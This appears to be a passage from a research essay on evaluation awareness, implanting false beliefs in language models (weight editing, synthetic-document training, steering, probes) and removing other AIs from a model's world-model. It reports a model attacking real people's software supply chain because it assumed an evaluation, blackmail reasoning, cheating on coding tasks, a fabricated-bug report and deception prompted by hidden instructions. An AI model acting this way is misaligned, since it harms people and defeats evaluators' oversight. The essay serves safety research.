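Suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on models and their judges, contrasts two findings. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert misbehaviour. In 2026 Google DeepMind researchers found that the effect of recognising an artificial scenario depended on what Gemini thought the scenario was for. Gemini behaved less ethically when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise, and in one reasoning trace it treated blackmail as the solution to the puzzle.

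The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

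That last result complicates any attempt to change the belief. The model's answer to a direct question conflicted with the premise it acted on, much as the model that identified the passage's language as French kept writing in Spanish. Someone who checks an edit by asking the model might therefore miss that it corrected the answer but left the premise in place. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

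People can also change this belief from outside. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI advises giving test environments realistic data and tool responses to prevent suspicion. In the opposite direction, peralice (2026) told models that their environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, using a single line at the start of a programming task that tempts them to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*).

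| Change | Model | Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove thoughts of a test | Sonnet 4.5 | Attempts blackmail | 0% | 7% |
| Mention a benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Cheats | 57% | 53% |
| Mention a benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Cheats | 34% | 7% |

peralice did this work in a couple of days, with one environment, and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, the effect of the belief changed greatly between two consecutive versions of a model, so a measurement on one version is a poor guide to the next. The line also tells the model more than that it is being tested. A benchmark "of agent behaviour" hints at what the examiners are looking for.

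### Editing one fact in the weights

Steering lasts only as long as someone applies it. To change a stored belief, researchers have to change the weights. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues did this by treating part of one layer as a lookup table. A matrix of weights, W, turns a key k, which stands for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, into a value Wk, which carries facts about it. To replace that value with a new one, v\*, in which the tower is in Rome, one can set

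W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v\*. For any other key, the value moves only in proportion to how much that key overlaps with k. If the overlap is 5%, the other fact receives 5% of the change, and if there is none, it stays the same. (The full method also takes into account which keys are common, so as to disturb them less.)

This protects unrelated facts from the edit, but also connected ones. After the edit, the model uses the altered key when asked where the Eiffel Tower stands, but when asked which famous tower stands in Paris, it looks up Paris, whose entry is unchanged. The formula doesn't account for the dependence between the two facts.

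In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this with about 5,000 edits, checking whether the facts implied by each edit also changed. For example, if a man has a new father, he also has new siblings. Editing methods often failed to update the implied facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The edit described earlier, which only partly moved the Louvre to Rome, shows the same weakness in generated text.

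In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, more fairly by breaking a detailed false story into many single-sentence claims and editing in each one. The method still did poorly on all their tests, often implanting one aspect of the story without the others.

### Documents from a world where the claim is true

Training on synthetic documents works better. Rowan Wang and colleagues developed the method in 2025, and it imitates how a model learns facts in the first place, from many texts that take them for granted. Slocum and colleagues' version has three steps:

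1. They write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true. One such claim is that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.
2. A language model plans different kinds of document that would exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then writes and revises them.
3. They train an existing assistant on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document starts with a short tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brings up the claim in unrelated conversations.

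A one-sentence claim leaves open what else would change if it were true. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, the year might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. The people who write the description in the first step decide how far the consequences run and what else stays as it was, the same choices that came up earlier with suppositions about other AIs. The model learns their answer and doesn't have to work one out.

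Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They compared the results with those from AlphaEdit and from a prompt asserting the claim. For the prompt, they used the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The first tests checked whether the model used the claim when nobody mentioned it. A model that accepts the cake claim should set the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, describe different safety rules for commercial bakeries, and give a different estimate of what bakeries spend on oven maintenance.

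The prompt and the documents both passed these tests for most claims, but editing did not. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, a model that had learned the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The variety of the documents was a main reason the effects spread this far, since training on paraphrases of the original description generalised less well.

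### Resistance to challenge

Claims the models had learned from documents held up better than claims given in a prompt when the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This greatly reduced belief in claims from a prompt but only slightly reduced belief in claims learned from documents. In another test, a second AI spent four turns arguing that the claim was false and pointing out contradictions. Models trained on documents usually kept their position, and often tried to persuade the other AI by citing details of the invented world.

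More reasoning didn't help the model reject implanted claims either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, and had it think for longer and more critically. In one case it recalled that 350°F is common advice, weighed the two temperatures and chose the implanted 450°F. The model rarely reversed a view it had settled on early in its reasoning. The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens, which is short for the reasoning models of 2026, because the model then began to repeat itself.

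How well a claim takes depends on how plausible it was beforehand.

| Kind of claim | Example | Survives challenge | Strict probes can tell it from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event the model has read about | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | For 2 of 5 claims |
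| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Sometimes not | Yes |

The success in the top row is less impressive than it looks. For these claims, the researchers took surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and trained the model on documents in which they hadn't happened. The model already tended to believe this before that training, so its beliefs didn't have to change much.

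The clearest failure is the attempt to make a model believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it, it identified the law as wrong. The true law was evidently still in the weights, and the wording of the request determined which law the model used. This state fails Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard for belief, even though the model acts on it.

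### What probes find in an implanted belief

Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on general knowledge, then applied them to implanted false claims. When a claim had been implanted by training the model on documents, the probes usually classified it as true and the original fact as false. They did the same when the claim came only from a prompt. Models readily drop prompted claims under pressure, so a probe classifying a claim as true is weak evidence that the model will keep believing it.

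The stricter probes in the table came from a test designed to detect implants. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 true facts the model had already learned. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The true implants kept the probe from succeeding merely by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents. The probe detected all the false claims except the most plausible ones.

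A model may represent a claim differently and still believe it. When the researchers examined the probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found that it relied partly on features for how normal a text seems and partly on features for hypothetical scenarios. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which could explain why the probe used the normality features. Its use of the hypothetical features is more troubling, because a model might hold an implanted claim somewhat as it holds the premise of a thought experiment. A capable model that knew about the method could also use these internal differences to work out which of its beliefs someone had planted.

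Slocum and colleagues found some evidence against that worry: implanting beliefs worked at least as well in larger models, and it still worked when the models knew about the technique. Researchers have since used implanted beliefs as a tool, for instance to teach versions of o3 what graders supposedly prefer. The synthetic documents used to implant beliefs clearly influence what models do, but their effects may go beyond the intended claim. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned about ways to cheat on programming tasks from such documents. Before any reinforcement learning, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" already appeared on the J-lens as the model began to answer ordinary coding requests.

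### Training what a model would say if asked

Gurnee and colleagues also developed a method that changes a model's silent reasoning without asserting any fact. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. They took 10,000 unfinished tasks, interrupted each with a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained Haiku 4.5 to reply with a reflection based on Anthropic's published principles. They then tested the model without interrupting it or asking it to reflect.

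In one test, the model acted as an agent that had fabricated a software bug and had to report on its progress. Training lowered its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other, a system prompt contained a hidden instruction to deceive users, and the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the directions for words like "ethical" and "honest" raised the first score to 0.22 and the second to 0.23. The training had therefore worked largely by bringing those concepts into the model's reasoning.

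This experiment dealt with principles rather than facts about the world, but its last step would also be useful in tests of implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues measured whether a model's answers fit a false claim and, separately, whether probes classified the claim as true. Neither measurement shows that the state the probes detect causes the answers. Someone could test this by removing the concepts that the documents introduced and checking whether the model goes back to giving 350°F as the oven temperature.

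The belief-depth tests also used only isolated claims. A new baking temperature, for example, affects recipes, ovens and budgets, and a few paragraphs can cover most of the consequences. Slocum and colleagues caution that many safety applications may require larger systems of connected beliefs, which they did not test.

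## What would it take to remove other AIs from a model's world-model?

Researchers have implanted isolated claims in models, but the belief that other powerful AIs exist is tied to many other beliefs about companies, chips, jobs and who writes what. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues listed a more general open question, which was what happens if people condition a model by fixing its internal states instead of its inputs. They thought tools as powerful as a solution to ELK could let people condition directly on the absence of other AIs, though they did not consider such tools strictly necessary for their plan. A brief search found no direct attempt since then. The closest results come from small artificial worlds and from steering simpler beliefs.

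### Changing the starting odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that prompts and steering change a model's beliefs in different ways. A prompt supplies evidence, while steering changes how likely the model considers something before it sees any evidence. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 answers by a character with a certain personality, such as a psychopath, and measured how likely the model was to answer in the same way. Their formula is

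log odds = b + a·m + γN¹⁻ᵅ

Here b is the model's starting belief, m is the steering strength and N is the number of example answers. The other letters are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities for steering strengths left out of the fitting.

If beliefs about the world work the same way, steering could reduce a model's belief in other AIs further than prompts can. In the earlier table, a hidden hostile AI that started at 1% became 91% likely after an observation that would happen one time in 1,000 without it. Steering that divided the starting odds by 1,000 would reduce this to 1%. But strong enough evidence can outweigh any fixed shift. If the observation were a hundred times less likely without the AI, the probability would rise to 50%. To rule the AI out, people would have to hold the model's belief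 in it at zero throughout the text.

Bigelow and colleagues tested personality traits and a sentiment task, not beliefs about the world. Their formula covers only yes/no concepts and fails when the steering is very strong. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models it had no clear effect.

### Finding the belief

To find a direction for "other powerful AIs exist", researchers could compare a model's activations on texts from worlds with and without such AIs. In real text, though, the existence of powerful AIs correlates with the date. A direction computed from texts from 2015 and 2026 would also encode the year, company names and changes in style, so removing it might make the model predict text from 2015 rather than text from a present without powerful AIs. Stories set in a present without them would avoid this correlation, but the direction might then encode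 the difference between fiction and fact.

People would also have to decide what counts as a powerful AI. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) criticizes researchers for often testing edits on vague claims, such as that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. "No powerful AIs exist" is similarly vague, because it doesn't settle whether the imagined world has chess programs, search engines or machine translation.

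Removing other AIs from a model's world-model would be easier if the model kept everything it knows about the world in one place. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that capable models will do this, because facts from one area often matter in another. For example, a model that plays chess against someone while arguing with them can use the argument to predict their moves. The essay acknowledges that present models don't seem to work this way, since editing a fact about cheese doesn't change what a model believes about particular kinds of cheese. The essay suggests that researchers may have overlooked a unified world-model, or that one becomes useful only in more capable systems. If a model's knowledge is scattered, researchers would have to find and change every part that depends on other AIs.

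Even simple beliefs can be hard to change. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes a test in which a model tracks its position among nine points on a graph. Changing the features found by sparse autoencoders had essentially no effect on where the model believed it was. A newer method worked for four of the nine points.

Another approach is to recover the world-model from a system's choices. *General agents contain world models* proves that this can work by giving an agent pairs of incompatible goals. The goal it pursues reveals which it considers more achievable, and many such choices reveal the probabilities of events. The proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, but it could not observe a hidden AI. The proof also guarantees little about rare events. Even for an agent that performs perfectly on goals with up to 201 steps, the possible error for an event with a 1% probability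 is about one percentage point, so the agent could treat the event as almost impossible. The paper also proves that the choices of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about these probabilities. A model trained only to predict the next token may be closer to that case.

### Conditioning or intervening?

To use a world-state conditional, people need to read the model's belief but don't need to change it. They could have the model write many documents, ask an honest reporter whether each comes from a world with other powerful AIs, and discard those that do. If 91% come from such a world, people would need about 11 attempts on average to get one usable document. The reporter would have to be very reliable. Even if it missed only 1% of the documents from worlds with other powerful AIs, the missed documents would make up about 9% of those that people kept.

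Conditioning also shifts beliefs about the causes of AI, as in the chips example, and the shift grows as the period without AI gets longer. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that AI research is progressing and a 20% chance that it has stalled. The probability that someone builds a powerful AI is 20% a year if research is progressing and 1% a year if it has stalled. Conditioning on ten years without a powerful AI raises the chance that research has stalled from 20% to 68%. Most of the predicted documents would then come from a world where AI research went badly, which might also affect the safety research that people want to use.

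An intervention would keep the chance of a stall at 20%, but people would have to apply it every year. If they only removed any AI that existed at the start, there would still be a 73% chance that somebody would build one within ten years. Blocking every attempt produces a strange world in which research usually progresses but never succeeds. Hubinger and colleagues warn that people in a very unlikely world might conclude that they are in a simulation and act differently as a result. Their example is a company that bases its decisions on interviews with a simulated Bill Gates, who might work out what his answers are for.

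It isn't clear that changing a model's activations would act purely as an intervention or purely as conditioning. The change affects what the network computes afterwards, and the order of computation need not match the order of cause and effect in the world. Removing AIs would lower the network's estimate of the demand for chips if it infers that demand from the existence of AIs, but not if it infers the existence of AIs from the demand. One change could therefore act as an intervention for some beliefs and as conditioning for others. It could also affect related concepts. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model's belief about sadness in a story also changed its belief about anger.

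To generate a counterfactual, the model must also infer the background conditions that produced the actual history and then keep them fixed. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that several sets of conditions usually fit the same observations. Without well-calibrated probabilities for these conditions, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached" (*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, 2026).

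For borrowing research, the most promising option may be to combine a prompt with a world-state conditional. The prompt would give an ordinary reason why there are no AIs, such as a ban on exporting chip designs, and the conditional would rule out a hidden AI that faked the news. People, rather than the model, could then choose a cause that does little harm to research, without having to make it very likely.

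### The model's own existence

A capable model may know that it is a powerful AI, which is evidence that others exist. Suppose a model of its size is 50 times more likely to exist in a world with other powerful AIs than in a world without them, because their developers would use similar chips and methods. If steering had reduced the odds of other AIs to 1 to 1,000, the model's knowledge of itself would raise those odds to 1 to 20. Hubinger and colleagues mention size, architecture and amount of training data as facts about itself that a model might use in this way.

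A predictive model might treat its own existence as fixed and imagine only histories in which someone builds it. Asking only about the past might not prevent this, because a model trained on data up to a certain date might not know how long its developers took to build it, and could predict that it existed earlier than it did. Removing only the model itself might not be enough either. If similar models remain in the imagined world, it could expect them to give the same answers as it does, and choose an answer that would come true if they all gave it.

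However, a model can predict what would follow from a premise without believing it. Hubinger and colleagues note that predicting a world without other AIs should work whether or not the model thinks it is in that world. An assistant can plan a dinner set in 1850 while still believing that it is a computer program. The intervention should therefore change the imagined world but not the model's beliefs about its own situation, which requires researchers to distinguish the two inside the network.

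Developers could also try to use a model that knows nothing about itself. At first, training on text prediction does little to make a model learn about its own situation, and the model can predict people who understand that situation without understanding it itself. But Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the model to stay ignorant, because knowing how AI companies select data and train models eventually helps with prediction.

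### Does the change reach the predictions?

The clearest evidence that a change can fail to spread comes from an artificial world built by Hase and colleagues. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on simple sentences about 100,000 facts. Some facts made others more likely, as when where someone studied affected their probable occupation. They then edited one fact at a time and compared the results with what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude.

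After the edit, the model always gave the new fact when asked directly. But when the edit should have changed a second fact about the same subject, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. In one example, changing a woman's university should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the inference. It didn't even come to accept a statement that the new fact "is true". The study used one editing method on a small model, and larger models may do better.

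Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, had more success with a network that predicts how two discs move and collide. Its hidden state has 192 numbers. They compared the hidden states for pairs of histories that were identical until one disc's speed changed, and found they could reproduce the speed change by moving the state along just four directions. After a single edit of this kind, the network predicted the next 12 steps without new observations. Its predictions followed the altered course in the simulator closely enough to pass tests set in advance, including comparisons with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. The edit's effect soon spread from the four directions to the rest of the hidden state.

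The same method failed these tests when Liu and Chen tried to change a disc's position instead of its speed. It also relied on training examples of altered histories. A simulator can supply any number of these, but nobody has a set of documents from a present without AIs.

To test whether a language model has truly lost its belief in other AIs, researchers could start with indirect questions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest telling the model that someone has invented an advanced technology, such as molecular nanotechnology, and asking whether humans or AIs did it. They also suggest comparing who the model thinks wrote expert work with who it thinks wrote amateur work. A model that had lost the belief should also predict lower electricity demand from data centres.

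A model could pass all of these tests and still predict text written by a hidden AI that writes like a person. The text would look the same, so people would have to determine from the model's internal states whether it represents the author as a human or an AI. This is the ELK problem for a single fact. Hase and colleagues raise a related problem: if a language model simulates many people, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. The edit might remove the simulated people's belief in powerful AIs while the model continues to predict a world that contains them.

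### If people had solved ELK, why imagine another world?

The plan to borrow research from an imagined world was supposed to work without ELK, so it seems circular if removing other AIs requires ELK. With a solution to ELK, the owner of the vault could search for plans and ask an honest reporter whether the diamond would really be safe. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* lists other uses for full access to a world-model, including training a new AI to pursue goals defined in terms of the world-model's contents.

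But ELK reveals only what a model already represents. A model may have no belief about whether an untested alignment method works, in which case an honest reporter would say it doesn't know. Predicting five years of work by good researchers makes the model do some of that work, one step at a time. Conditioning could therefore produce ideas that were not in the model beforehand, and ELK could help people check who the model thinks is producing them.

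This reply doesn't show that the researchers have to be imaginary. People with a complete solution to ELK could have an AI agent do the research and ask whether it was trying to mislead them, which might be simpler and would avoid the limit on what humans could achieve. The imagined world would be most useful if people could reliably read or change one of a model's beliefs before they could do so for all of them. Planning safely with a predictor requires honest answers about anything a plan might affect, while borrowing research may require only knowing whether the imagined world contains other powerful AIs.

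### Dangers that would remain

Removing every AI from the imagined world would deal with hostile AI authors and forecasts that influence one another. A model could still give weight to the possibility that its data comes from a simulation, and the predicted researchers could still make mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor might search for useful programs as part of its reasoning and run a dangerous one. An honest predictor's only objective is accuracy, which doesn't penalize running such a program.

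People could also misuse the method. A government might ask for weapon designs from a world in which a global war had prevented advanced AI. Terrorists might ask about a world in which a pandemic had prevented it, then try to build the virus that caused the pandemic. Others might skip the precautions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a member of a careful team who asks about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity and receives a manipulative answer from a future AI.

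### An experiment

Researchers could test most of these requirements in a simulated economy like the one suggested earlier for counterfactual histories. Its companies would buy equipment that gives them a chance of building a "machine" that solves puzzles and makes forecasts better than people do. People and machines would write reports, some machines under human names. The researchers would train a language model of around 100 million parameters on the reports alone. They could also rerun any simulated history without its machines.

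They would then try to remove the machines from the model's world-model by prompting, by using a probe to help discard documents, by steering, and by training on synthetic documents. The simulator would supply the correct answer for each kind of supposition.

| Quantity | World-state conditional | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports written by machines | None | None | None |
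| Earlier spending on equipment | Lower than usual | As usual | As it actually was |
| Later prices | Recalculated, with lower spending | Recalculated, with usual spending | Recalculated for that history |
| Weather | As usual | As usual | As it actually was |

The main measure would be how much of the error a method removes. If a method lowers the model's probability that a machine wrote a brilliant solution from 60% to 6%, it has removed 90% of the error, because the correct answer is zero. A reasonable standard would be to remove at least 90% of the error in everything that should change, including effects many years later, and to shift anything that should stay the same by no more than two percentage points. The result should hold for most of several newly trained models and clearly beat a random change of the same size.

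*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) recommends also testing kinds of intervention that were absent from training. Some of the models could therefore learn from reruns in which the simulator removed a company or a storm, but never a machine. Ordinary prediction error would be a poor substitute for these tests. In an artificial benchmark in *Do-JEPA* (2026), the model with the lowest error had no representation of which part of the world an action affects.

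*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives a check that doesn't need the simulator. Counterfactuals averaged over all the actual histories should match the intervention. In the earlier example with computer chips, chips are plentiful 98% of the time in the 41% of cases where another AI exists, and 68% of the time in the other 59%. The average is 80%, which matches the intervention.

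Researchers could study the effect of a language model's own existence by having it read some reports that describe the model itself and mention that people build such models mostly where machines already exist. They would then check whether its belief in machines had returned.

Finally, the researchers could test how well people would judge the result without a simulator. They would train a probe to detect machines using only cases that people inside the simulated world could have checked, then use it to estimate how many documents by hidden machines remained after each method. The simulator would give the true number. If the probe detected none when many remained, the same check on a real language model would give false reassurance.
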